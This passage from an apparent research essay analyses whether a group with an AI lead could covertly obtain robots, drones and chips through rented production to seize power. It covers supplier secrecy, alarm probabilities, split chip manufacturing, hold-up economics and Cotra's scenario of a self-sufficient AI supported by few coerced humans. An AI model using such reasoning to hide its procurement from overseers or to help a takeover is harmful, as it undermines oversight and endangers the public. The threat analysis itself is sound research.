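A state or a very large firm backed each buyer. Money was probably the least important part of that backing, because a frontier AI company could also spend $500 million on chips. States can survive being caught. Iraq and Libya lost shipments, but customs officers could not arrest Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi. The leaders of an American company could be arrested the day after a seizure, so one exposure might end their plan.

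None of the buyers had a strong AI either. One might have helped Khan's network most, by working out how an ordinary factory could make the harder parts. It is less clear that an AI would have prevented the exposures. TechInsights opened a processor, James saw tubes on a factory floor, and the CIA had penetrated the factory. Better designs would not necessarily have denied them that access. Investigators can also use AI, though theirs would be weaker than the group's. Even simple software could have matched the two British orders in 1988 if officials had written down what the firms told them.

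The largest difference is that an AI company would be a respected customer at home, while these buyers were foreigners, or acted for foreigners, whom Western governments already distrusted. Two of the three programmes ended at a port, but a well-known American company buying American-made goods for an American warehouse would send nothing through customs. The goods would also be lawful, so suspicious officials would need some other ground for seizing them. Bull's company aroused suspicion by refusing to name its customer, whereas an AI company ordering openly would give its own name and a believable purpose.

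That advantage is smaller for the goods the group might want most. Nearly all humanoid robots come from China, so a large order would probably cross at least one border and give a foreign government the chance to stop it.

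## What orders reveal to suppliers

The fifth condition is secrecy, meaning that nobody who could stop the group learns enough from its orders to do so in time. An order can reveal a product's design, how to make it, and the purpose and scale of the programme behind it. The purpose and scale would make a supplier or an official want to intervene, whereas a leaked design or production method mostly helps competitors and so threatens the group's lead more than its secrecy.

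A company that orders openly for a lawful purpose worries mainly about being copied, but a group with a hidden purpose has to worry about all three.

### What each document shows

| Document | Design | Production knowledge | Purpose and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Shape, material and tolerances of one part | Little, unless it prescribes a process | Sometimes the kind of machine |
| Parts list | Everything inside the product | Components that the customer knows will work | The kind of product |
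| Test specification | Required performance | Which faults matter and how to find them | Conditions of use |
| Forecast | Nothing | Nothing | Quantity and timing |
| Delivery address | Nothing | Nothing | Who receives the goods, and where |

A drawing reveals more about a part's purpose when the part is unusual. Iraq's steel tubes suggested gun barrels to a British defence scientist, while SCOPE's centrifuge parts could have belonged to many other machines.

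A parts list reveals more than orders for individual parts because it shows which parts will be used together. A list with 30 joint motors, two hands, several cameras and a battery almost certainly describes a humanoid robot. The list doesn't show what the robot will do, which may depend mostly on its software.

A test specification can reveal more about what the product is for. A supplier asked to test a robot in freezing rain can infer that it will probably be used outdoors, but not for what, since a farm robot would need the same test. The specification also contains much of the customer's production knowledge, because its limits are based on what went wrong in earlier builds.

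A supplier can use a forecast to estimate how many robots a buyer plans to build, even though the forecast contains no engineering. Suppose a motor maker receives an order for 300,000 joint motors. Without seeing the robot, it can work out that this is enough for roughly 7,000 to 11,000 humanoids, at 28 to 44 joints each.

The delivery address may reveal the final user or only an intermediary, such as the one in Dubai that SCOPE shipped its parts to. An AI company's own warehouse would attract less attention than a freight company's, as long as the AI company had some use for robots there.

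Suppliers also learn by asking questions. Documents often leave out things a maker needs to know, as the TEA laser study found, so the supplier's engineers will ask what a feature does and whether they can change it. A customer who refuses to explain may get a worse product. Refusing may also arouse suspicion, as it did when Gerald Bull's company would not name its customer.

### Secrecy agreements and patents

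Customers normally ask a supplier to sign a secrecy agreement before they send any files. The agreement forbids the supplier from sharing the information or using it for anything else. It works best against a large supplier with a reputation to protect and assets worth suing for.

Arruñada and Vázquez warn in *Cuando su fabricante contratista se convierte en su competidor* (2008), the Spanish reprint of a 2006 *Harvard Business Review* article, that enforcement lawsuits have uncertain results and can take years, while the customer keeps losing money. A competitor with a 3D scanner can copy the shape of a part in hours, even if the part took years to design.

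People also care less about these agreements as time passes. The journalist Patrick McGee interviewed more than 200 people who had worked at or with Apple for his book *Apple in China*. In the Hoover Institution's *How iPhones Built A Superpower With Patrick McGee* (2025), he said that people who had left longer ago tended to be more willing to talk. This would matter little to a group that needed a year of silence from people still working on its orders.

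A secrecy agreement offers less protection when someone reports a suspected crime. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. A foundry must also send the government any reports the export rules require, regardless of what it has promised its customer.

Patents do almost nothing to keep an invention secret. A patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention, but the owner has to describe it in the application, which patent offices usually publish after 18 months. The owner can leave some production knowledge out of the application, but then the patent doesn't protect that knowledge. A patent also doesn't stop anyone from asking why a company needs 10,000 units of its invention.

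Many companies have therefore kept their most sensitive work in their own plants. According to Arruñada and Vázquez, Sony Ericsson outsourced only older phones that others had already copied. Cisco kept its own capacity for prototypes and its most advanced routers. Alcatel began selling most of its roughly 100 plants in 2000 but kept half a dozen for new and high-technology products. A group that followed these examples would order ordinary parts but would still need its own factory to make the inventions that gave it an advantage.

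### Dividing a chip between two plants

The best-studied way to hide a design from its manufacturer is split manufacturing. A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. One plant makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, then ships the unfinished wafers to a second plant, which adds the rest. The first plant sees what *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) calls a "sea of largely unconnected gates". A gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. The second plant sees the upper wiring but not the gates it connects.

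The method suits a customer who can't afford an advanced chip plant but can afford, or trusts, a simpler one. The transistors need the most advanced equipment, while the upper wiring is much easier to make. According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed it to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in about 2006. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, took up the idea in a programme called Trusted Integrated Chips. Under its plan (IARPA, 2011), the outside foundry would use 15 to 25 masks, the stencils that pattern a chip's layers, and a secure American plant would use the last one to eight.

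Researchers have shown that chips made this way can work. Perez and Pagliarini cite demonstrations with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent. SemiWiki reproduces the summary of a 2014 conference paper that reports working test chips made on a 130-nanometre process, already old at the time. The paper found that splitting after the first metal layer was secure and made the chips barely slower or larger.

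Split manufacturing was still not part of the normal supply chain by 2020. It requires two plants with compatible processes and operators willing to work together. The designer may also have to rework standard memory blocks, which typically use four or five metal layers and so may cross the split. A group that wanted leading-edge chips would have to persuade one of very few foundries to release unfinished wafers, then find or build a second plant it trusted.

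In NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), an American defence-industry working group concluded that, even with such methods, a chip whose logic had to stay confidential still needed a foundry accredited by the Defense Department. But the most advanced process available at an accredited foundry was 32 nanometres, well behind the commercial leaders. The group suggested that designers could sometimes divide the circuit into separate chips and put the secret logic in only one of them, though this would raise development costs and reduce performance somewhat. It also noted that designers of complex new products increasingly put sensitive algorithms in software, which the foundry never receives.

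### How much the first plant can work out

The first plant can try to guess the missing wires. Design software puts connected gates close together to save space and make signals arrive sooner, so the nearest available gate is often the right one. The plant can also rule out some candidates because an output has to connect to an input, a gate can drive only a limited load, and a cut wire often points towards its destination.

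Perez and Pagliarini compare published attacks of this kind:

| Attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, circuit laid out in separate blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest match, no separate blocks | 3,513 | 42% |
| Nearest match, no separate blocks | 94,249 | Under 1% |
| Several clues combined | 3,513 | 93% |
| Several clues combined | 94,249 | 17% |
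| Nearest match by gate position | 847,000 | 5.5% |

The earliest attack, published in 2013, recovered 96 percent of connections on average, but its test circuits averaged only about 1,300 gates. Attacks recover far fewer connections as circuits grow, because each loose end has many more possible partners. One method recovered under 1 percent of connections in an 847,000-gate circuit, but its list of candidates included the right one 82 percent of the time.

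Chen and colleagues got a far more worrying result with a different approach, treating every possible connection as a switch and using a logic solver to find settings that made the circuit behave correctly. Even for a circuit with 94,249 gates, they recovered a version that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, though its wires may run differently. But attacks of this kind normally need a working chip to check the guesses against, and the foundry may not have one if the customer, unlike Huawei, keeps every finished chip off the market.

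It is unclear how these results apply to an AI processor. At about four transistors per gate, a chip with 30 billion transistors has nearly 9,000 times as many gates as the 847,000-gate circuit. That makes it harder to work out, but such processors also repeat the same blocks many times, so an attacker who worked out one block would have a good start on the others.

Even an attacker who knows every connection has only a list of gates and wires and still has to work out what they do. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research, describes four steps for doing this: dividing the circuit, identifying its modules, recovering the algorithm and making sense of the whole.

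AI can now do some of this for small circuits. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether language models could turn lists of gates back into readable designs. Given a whole circuit at once, Anthropic's Sonnet and one of OpenAI's GPT models recovered some designs with 900 to 1,200 gates but failed on some much smaller ones. The researchers then changed how one circuit encoded its internal states, without changing its behaviour. Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had recovered the original in all ten attempts but recovered the altered version in only one of ten. A more specialised method, which first cuts the circuit into carefully chosen pieces, still succeeded in all five runs. Disguising a design therefore works better against a casual attacker than a well-prepared one, and attackers' tools are improving.

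Hiding the wiring may not protect a group that fears being stopped, though. The first plant still knows which process it is running, how large each chip is, roughly how many transistors it has and how many wafers the customer ordered. From this, the plant can tell that the customer is buying 50,000 large processors. The American foundry rule relies on measures like these.

### What suppliers learn from their customers

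Suppliers also gain production knowledge that they can use for themselves or for other customers. According to Arruñada and Vázquez, some become competitors because contract manufacturers' costs converge as they reach an efficient size, which makes it harder to earn a good margin from assembly. They then move into the research, design and marketing that their customers used to do. The article's examples are Lenovo, the appliance maker Haier and the television maker TCL, all contractors that became some of the largest companies in their industries.

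Some of the article's other examples are weaker evidence that suppliers learn by supplying, because the companies seem to have paid for knowledge that their customers hadn't taught them. BenQ, a Taiwanese contractor, bought Siemens's mobile phone business in 2005, and its German phone subsidiary filed for insolvency the following year. The Chinese car maker SAIC had made cars for Volkswagen and General Motors, but it still bought the plans for three Rover models from MG Rover.

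In *Learning by Supplying*, Alcacer and Oxley (2011) tested the idea more systematically, using data on supply contracts, patents and new phones in the mobile phone industry from 1995 to 2007. After firms began supplying phones to other companies, they filed more patents and launched more phones under their own names. The effect was larger for suppliers with several customers and grew with experience. Working for technically advanced customers led to more patents, but apparently only for suppliers that already had some.

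These results were preliminary, and the firms that win supply contracts may be ones that were already improving. Even if supplying causes the learning, few suppliers become major competitors. Alcacer and Oxley call Taiwan's HTC an exception. Wu, who co-wrote a theoretical study of suppliers that try to become competitors, expects most to fail, according to *When a supplier becomes a competitor* (2015).

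Apple's suppliers in China learned a great deal because Apple taught them. Most companies design products that factories already know how to make. McGee says Apple designed what it wanted and then sent engineers to work out with the factories how to make it. The engineers installed machines, trained staff and spent much of their time on the factory floor. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, took Apple's small early orders partly because he expected to learn from such a demanding customer.

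Lens Technology, for example, worked with Apple on cutting, shaping and strengthening phone glass. Apple then encouraged suppliers like Lens to also work for makers of Android phones, so that they wouldn't go bankrupt if Apple changed its design. Some of what the suppliers had learned therefore went to Apple's competitors with Apple's approval.

How much all this helped China is disputed. In an interview with McGee, WBUR (2025) put the number of Chinese workers Apple had trained at 28 million and quoted an Apple engineer who thought China was now using that training against the company. Most of those workers can't have learned advanced production engineering. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* (2025) rejects McGee's view that the Chinese state has captured Apple, but agrees that China received a "huge transfer of knowledge and expertise".

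A group that ordered brackets would reveal almost nothing to its suppliers. If it wanted a gearbox nobody had made before, it would have to develop the manufacturing process with the supplier, as Apple does, and the supplier's engineers would remember the process.

### The chance that somebody raises an alarm

A customer can limit what any one supplier learns by dividing the work. But this brings more suppliers into contact with the programme, and any of them could become suspicious. Suppose the group uses 50 suppliers and each independently has a 2 percent chance of raising an alarm. The chance that at least one does is

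1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 percent. A single supplier that saw everything could have a 30 percent chance of raising an alarm and still be the safer choice. With 50 suppliers, the individual chance would have to fall below about 0.7 percent to do better than that.

It might well fall that far, because someone who makes an ordinary bracket has no reason to be suspicious, and a distributor sells standard motors to many robot companies. The 2 percent is only an illustration. The real figure would range from nearly zero for screws to much higher for an unusual part ordered in large quantities.

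Suppliers' chances of raising an alarm are also correlated. If a newspaper reported that an AI company was secretly building robots, many suppliers would check their order books that day. For a given average chance that a supplier raises an alarm, this correlation makes it more likely that none does. But if there is an alarm, officials may hear from several suppliers at once and be more likely to believe them.

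An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it, which took nearly two years in Walter Somers's case. If officials followed up only one alarm in four, the chance that any given supplier led to an investigation would be 0.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of 50 did would be about 22 percent.

Someone has to assemble the product, however finely the group divides the work. Suppose each of the 50 part makers sees only a little and has a 0.2 percent chance of raising an alarm, while the assembler sees the whole product and has a 20 percent chance. The chance that at least one part maker raises an alarm is about 10 percent, and including the assembler brings the total to about 28 percent. Dividing the parts more finely would then hardly help. The group would need its own plant to avoid hiring an assembler.

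On-demand platforms have a similar weakness. Xometry may send each of 50 parts to a different shop, so no shop sees more than one, but Xometry has all 50 files.

### How long people can keep a secret

The group's own members could also give it away. The best-known attempt to calculate this risk is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He assumes that *N* people know a secret and want to keep it, and that each has a small chance *p* per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. If *N* stays constant, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

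L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals. For PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about it, that exposure took six years, and that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then. This gives a *p* of about four in a million. His estimate from the Tuskegee syphilis study was nearly the same. His estimate from an FBI scandal over misleading forensic evidence, for which he used 500 people and six years, was about 60 times higher.

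At the low rate, about 12,900 people could keep a secret for a year with a 5 percent risk of exposure, compared with only about 215 at the high rate. The range is too wide to judge a medium-sized programme with much confidence. A very small group could probably last a year at either rate, since 20 people would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of being exposed even at the high one.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the model rests on too little evidence. It uses only three cases, all exposed, which would make *p* too high. But Grimes counted whole workforces instead of only the people who knew, which makes *p* too low. If only 300 people at the agency had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a *p* 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to favour the conspirators, and accepts that using exposed cases may bias the result the other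 way.

Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the three people who exposed these scandals were insiders who discovered what others were doing, not conspirators themselves. Grimes later corrected an equation in *Correction* (2016), but the error affected only cases where the number of conspirators changes. A critic in Little Atoms also thought the mistake made little difference and that the real problem was putting improbable assumptions into a standard probability curve.

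Grimes's model fits a group's leaders better than its suppliers. A machinist who doesn't know the secret can't betray it, but has no reason to hide what the parts look like. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, who exposed both Sophgo's chips and the shipment to Libya. For a small group that places large orders, the main risk is probably that an outsider works out what it is doing.

### Sharing AI methods with a supplier

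A group with an AI lead may have to leave some of its advantage with its suppliers, a problem ordinary customers don't have. Forethought thinks that AI guidance could raise factories' output about tenfold, but to get any such gain from a supplier, the group has to let the supplier use its methods.

The group could keep the AI on its own servers and send the supplier only instructions, such as to heat the glue four degrees more and wait another 20 seconds. But workers have to see the instructions to follow them, and the machines probably record the new settings. After a few months, the supplier would have a set of improved procedures that it could use without the AI.

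Many of the methods the group would share with a supplier would help only with the group's own product. The right temperature for one glue on one production line is of little use to a competitor making something else. But the supplier can apply better scheduling, machine maintenance and worker training to every customer's orders. A large increase in output would require these broader improvements, so the group would have to share its most widely useful methods to get the largest gains.

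A sudden improvement at a plant would also reveal how good the group's AI was. If output doubled within weeks, the plant's workers, other customers and parts suppliers would notice. An AI company could present the work as a trial of a commercial product, which would be believable if the gain were modest. But if the gain far exceeded what any product on the market could deliver, competitors would learn how far ahead the company was.

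One reply is that copying takes too long to matter. Apple's suppliers built their skills over about 15 years. If the group needs its lead for only a year, it may not care what a supplier can make three years later. Hagen reports the philosopher David Coady's similar point that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy to succeed.

This is a good reply for the design and most production knowledge. A supplier may copy a part within hours, but it still needs months of tooling and testing to make complete robots in volume, and it faces the same shortages as everyone else. Copying could be faster if a rival AI company were only a few months behind, because its AI could turn the supplier's records into working procedures much sooner than people could.

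The reply doesn't help with purpose and scale, because an official who learns about them during the lead can act at once. It is also weaker for a company that orders openly and starts years before its lead. Starting early makes late deliveries less of a problem but gives suppliers and competitors years to learn from whatever the company has shared.

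## Who controls production that is rented

Control, the last of the six conditions, fails if a supplier or a government can cut off something the group still needs. If the group's robots have arrived without anyone raising an alarm, it owns those robots, but it doesn't own the next batch or the machines that make the spare parts, and nobody at the factory has promised to keep working for it. Economists have studied a milder version of this problem since the 1930s, when they began to ask why companies make some things themselves and buy others.

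### Why companies own factories

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer instead makes one contract, in which a worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay. A factory owner can tell the night shift to make gearboxes instead of pumps, whereas a customer who wants the same change has to ask for a new quotation.

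A long contract only partly solves this. The further ahead buyers look, the less they know about what they will want, so they have to leave the details open. Coase thought this mattered less for goods than for services, because a buyer can state the main points of an order for goods in advance. By his reasoning, open details are no great obstacle to ordering 10,000 finished robots, but they matter more if the group wants a plant to stay at its disposal while its plans change.

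Strong AI might even make renting more attractive, since it could compare prices and draft contracts at almost no cost. Renting production is an old practice. Coase mentions that Lancashire weavers could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit.

Oliver Williamson was more interested in what happens after the two sides sign. In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), he summarised his finding that simple contracts usually work well when the assets are generic, such as a milling machine that can cut anybody's parts. Ownership becomes more attractive when the assets suit only one relationship, such as a mould for one robot's casing, and when something unforeseen happens with a lot at stake. In UBS's profile of Williamson, the economist Oliver Hart illustrates this with a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first they compete. Once one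 of them has built there, the owners of the mine and the plant can't easily replace each other.

Either side can then exploit the other, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a customer keeps its tooling at one supplier. Moving production elsewhere would cost $10 million and take six months, a delay the customer would pay $40 million to avoid. The supplier can then demand up to $50 million more for the next batch before the customer is better off leaving. A group with a one-year AI lead might pay almost any sum to avoid losing six months. But a supplier that doesn't know about the deadline can't charge for it, so secrecy gives the group some protection.

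Economists' favourite example of hold-up is disputed. In 1919, General Motors bought a non-controlling stake in Fisher Body and signed a ten-year contract that made Fisher its exclusive supplier of car bodies. It bought the rest of the company in 1926. Langlois (2018) describes in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* how an influential 1978 paper presented this purchase as an escape from hold-up. Coase later challenged that account, according to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006).

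Apple has relied on a few assemblers for decades, so hold-up is manageable for some companies. One reason is presumably that a supplier who exploited Apple would lose future orders. A group planning one huge purchase and then a seizure of power would have no future orders to offer, although a supplier who took it for an ordinary customer would still expect some.

### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

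Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, returns to the example of the power plant and the mine. The power company and the mine's owner sign a long-term contract that sets the quantity, quality and price of coal but doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner may be entitled to deliver it, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the power company had bought the mine, it could have ordered the mine's manager to switch and replaced a manager who refused.

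A contract for robots leaves many questions open. It may not settle who gets spare parts first in a shortage, or whether the supplier must keep producing after a newspaper calls the customer a threat to the country. The supplier owns the plant, so it decides these questions, subject to the law.

Hart adds that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could still demand a huge raise for changing the coal. The group would have the same problem if it bought a gearbox plant that only the existing engineers could run.

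This theory probably understates the danger to the group. In the basic model, the two sides always reach an efficient deal once a gap in the contract appears, so a customer facing hold-up pays more but still gets the goods. But someone who discovers that a customer plans to overthrow the government may refuse to deal at any price.

### Who can stop supply

The supplier can refuse the next order without breaking a contract, and it can keep some control over goods it has already delivered. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machines from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, where they reportedly found that someone had locked them remotely. A group that has robots built to its own design and runs its own software on them is less exposed to this kind of control than one that buys a catalogue model.

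The supplier's staff can also stop work. Coase described employees as agreeing to obey their employer within limits, and the supplier's staff have no such agreement with the customer. In autumn 2022 workers left Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou over its Covid restrictions, others protested over pay, and Apple warned customers to expect longer waits. Staff can also object to what their work is used for. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. A supplier's workers would have a much stronger reason to refuse if they learned they were arming a coup.

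Other customers rarely try to stop anyone's supply, but in a shortage their prior claims may delay the group's next batch even if everyone at the plant is willing to make it.

Governments have the strongest powers. An export order can stop a shipment within days, as the Commerce Department's 2024 order to TSMC did for advanced AI chips bound for China. The Defense Production Act generally requires a supplier to accept priority orders for national defence, and shields it from claims by customers whose goods arrive late as a result. The government invoked the act for ventilators in 2020, and Congress has to renew it every few years. It also lets the president allocate materials and factory space directly. Officials would have to prove only that the government's order served national defence, which the act defines broadly, and not that a displaced customer had done anything wrong.

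These powers help whoever controls the government. A head of state could misuse military procurement to have the plot's orders filled first, and a company whose robots the Pentagon badly wanted could also get them priority. If the group seized power quickly, it would take over the powers that the government might otherwise have used to stop it.

Owning a factory gives limited protection against governments. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block management decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China responded within days by stopping exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, and Honda soon had to halt a car plant in Mexico because it was short of very cheap chips. Nexperia's Chinese parent lost control of much of the company even though it had bought it outright. A group that built its own factory would avoid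 hold-up by an assembler, but the local government could still send in the police.

### Whether one delivery would be enough

The group needs no further supply if it can do everything it needs to with the first delivery, so the answer depends on how long the goods have to last. The table covers 10,000 robots that each run eight hours a day without repairs. It assumes a constant failure rate, so the share still working after *h* hours of use is e^(−h/L), where *L* is the average life.

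| Time in use | Working if *L* is 500 hours | Working if *L* is 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8,900 | 9,900 |
| 1 month | 6,200 | 9,500 |
| 6 months | 540 | 7,500 |
| 1 year | 30 | 5,600 |

Both lifetimes are assumptions. The shorter one may be too long for heavy use, because some parts in the leading Chinese robots wear out within a week or two. Most failures would involve a single joint or sensor, so spare parts would help a great deal. Keeping all 10,000 robots running for a year would take about 58,000 repairs at the shorter lifetime, or 160 a day, and about 5,800 at the longer one. The group could order spares with the robots and strip parts from broken ones, but it would also need people or robots able to do the repairs.

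Davidson imagines a quick seizure in which drones take a few symbolic sites and other forces don't intervene. One delivery of drones could be enough for this, because they would need to work only for days. After that delivery, cutting off the group's supply would not stop the seizure.

Davidson's stock of about 10,000 drones would not be enough for a long fight. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about that many a month. If the army resisted, the group would need new drones just when every supplier knew what they were for.

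Computers last longer. A data centre full of AI chips can run for years with electricity, cooling and some spare parts, and Huawei kept using its TSMC chips after losing the supplier. The danger is that the group's rivals keep buying. If they double their computing power every year and the group adds none, a fourfold advantage disappears in two years.

In Davidson's open version, a company builds up a whole industrial base and relies on the threat of converting it to weapons. This could never work with a single delivery, because the threat consists of future production. If someone else owns the plants, they can remove the threat by refusing to convert them.

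### How many people a rented plant needs

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes that an AI population would be completely independent if it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers this plausible within five to ten years. Such a population would need robots to run the factories, chip plants, mines and power stations, and to repair everything in them.

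In her debate with Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants researchers to track how that number falls. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover. She imagines, for example, unskilled people wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces.

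Lee doubts that the number could fall so far. He argues that a robot may do 99 percent of a job, but a person has to be there for the rest, and the jobs are scattered. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20.

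Renting production doesn't lower Cotra's number. It relies on existing factories and their current workers, and those factories buy from thousands of others. Even if the group's AI directed every worker at a supplier through an earpiece, the workers could refuse to follow its instructions.

But Cotra's standard is stricter than a human group needs, because she is concerned with AI systems that might drive humanity extinct and would then have to manage without people. Human rulers have always depended on the labour of people who didn't choose them, and after most coups the power stations keep running because their staff still need wages. The group could depend on millions of workers as long as they didn't refuse together. It would be more vulnerable to the few hundred people at a critical plant who know what they are making and couldn't be replaced quickly.

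### Arrangements between renting and building

Several arrangements give a customer more control than a purchase order does. The mildest is to pay for capacity in advance. If the supplier spends the money on machines that suit only this customer, it also has something to lose and is less tempted by hold-up. If it buys ordinary machines, it has the customer's money and can sell the capacity to someone else.

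A customer that owns the machines in the supplier's plant, as Apple probably does, holds the residual rights over them. It can credibly threaten to take them away if they are milling machines that many people can operate. If the process is delicate, the customer needs the supplier to run the machines, and its position is closer to that of the mine owner in Hart's example, who cannot do without the manager.

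According to TechRadar, Amazon took a stake worth about $48 million in Gold Circuit Electronics, a Taiwanese supplier that makes circuit boards, in September 2026. That is very little money for Amazon and almost certainly far too little to control the company, but it may help Amazon hear about shortages early and get a response from managers before other customers do. General Motors also started with a partial stake in Fisher Body, but combined it with an exclusive contract.

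Buying whole factories goes much further. CUNY's journalism school reports that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, recently raised $100 billion to buy factories and automate them with AI. The 4,000 American precision shops that Chris Power counted have combined sales of about $50 billion a year. If the reported sum is right, it is twice what all of those shops would cost at a price of one year's sales.

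A group that buys existing factories gets the buildings, machines, permits and staff without waiting for construction, and it can change what the factories make once it has dealt with their existing contracts. For a group in a hurry, buying may be the best substitute for building, at least where the product needs no scarce equipment.

Hart's theory predicts that a manager who used to own the shop and keep the profit from every improvement will have less reason to think of improvements after selling it, because he now has to ask permission. Many owners of small shops are willing to sell because they are near retirement, but they may leave with knowledge that isn't in the drawings. Kyle Crum, who runs a precision manufacturer in Wisconsin, also told CUNY's reporter that AI developers often promise solutions that don't address manufacturers' problems. Workers can still leave after a purchase,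 and large purchases are hard to hide because American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities and wait before completing them.

### Why Musk wants his own chip plant

Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, is a current test of how far a customer with money can replace rented production it finds inadequate. Musk plans to make, package and test advanced processors and memory at a single complex in Texas.

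Musk's stated reason for building his own chip factory is capacity. He would buy all the chips that Samsung, TSMC and Micron could make, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Elon Musk Says He's Building the Largest Semiconductor Fab Ever*, but they will expand only as fast as they are comfortable with. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Coase observed in 1937 that rationing encourages companies to grow when it doesn't apply to what they make for themselves. He was thinking of government quotas, but suppliers who divide scarce chips among their customers create the same incentive.

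Musk may also have used contracts less than he could. SpaceX told investors that it has no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). A customer without such contracts is badly placed in a shortage, even if its owner is very rich.

An early estimate put the cost of the chip plant at $25 billion. By May, SpaceX expected it to cost at least $55 billion, and possibly $119 billion with later phases, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). Intel had joined the project in April, but Electrek (2026) reported in May that the partners had no binding terms.

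In October, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed that TSMC was discussing the Terafab project with Musk and insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant it took part in, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. He left open who would own it. About a week earlier, Musk had said that his companies would build and run Terafab themselves, though TSMC could rent part of it, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*.

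Musk also wants to modify standard chipmaking equipment and build his own where the standard equipment slows production. According to 박's newspaper, people in the industry think chipmakers fear losing their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor. Wei did not give this as his reason.

The disagreement fits the theory of residual control quite well. TSMC seems willing to let somebody else own the building, because the valuable decisions are about how to run the process, and its engineers are the ones who can make them. If one of the world's richest men can't rent TSMC's skills without accepting its management, a small group with an AI lead probably can't either. The group might do better if its AI could replace those engineers, but then TSMC would have even more reason to keep the group out.

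Building his own chip factory would not soon make Musk independent of contract manufacturers. Terafab aims for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a date Musk called "very aggressive" (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). A veteran analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects the project to take five to ten years.

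Terafab would also depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports, citing the company's filing, that SpaceX expects to keep buying much of its computing hardware from outside suppliers even if the plant succeeds.

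### Ordering the machines to build with

The group could rent production while it buys machines for its own factory, and stop renting when the factory is ready. This avoids some of the hold-up problem. A contract manufacturer may fear that a customer will learn its trade and leave, but a company that makes milling machines or robot arms is in business to equip other people's factories. Once installed, such a machine can work for 20 years with occasional spare parts.

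Musk suggested that millions of Tesla's humanoid robots could help to build and run the Terafab plant, according to CGTN (2026). Tesla would first have to make those robots with chips from its current suppliers.

How soon the group could move from renting production to relying on its own depends on the product. In the earlier example, 10,000 robots with an average life of 5,000 hours would need about 480 repairs a month. A modest plant could supply enough joints for those repairs and keep the stock of robots from shrinking. If the robots lasted only 500 hours, the plant would have to support 4,800 repairs a month, a much larger undertaking.

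If the new plant assembles joints from purchased gearboxes and boards, the group no longer depends on an assembler but still depends on the makers of those parts. It could make the gearboxes itself, but it would need to get grinding machines first. Some equipment for making circuit boards takes 30 months to arrive, and a chip plant takes years. Full independence would therefore take at least as long as the slowest of these steps, which is well beyond most guesses about how long an AI lead would last.

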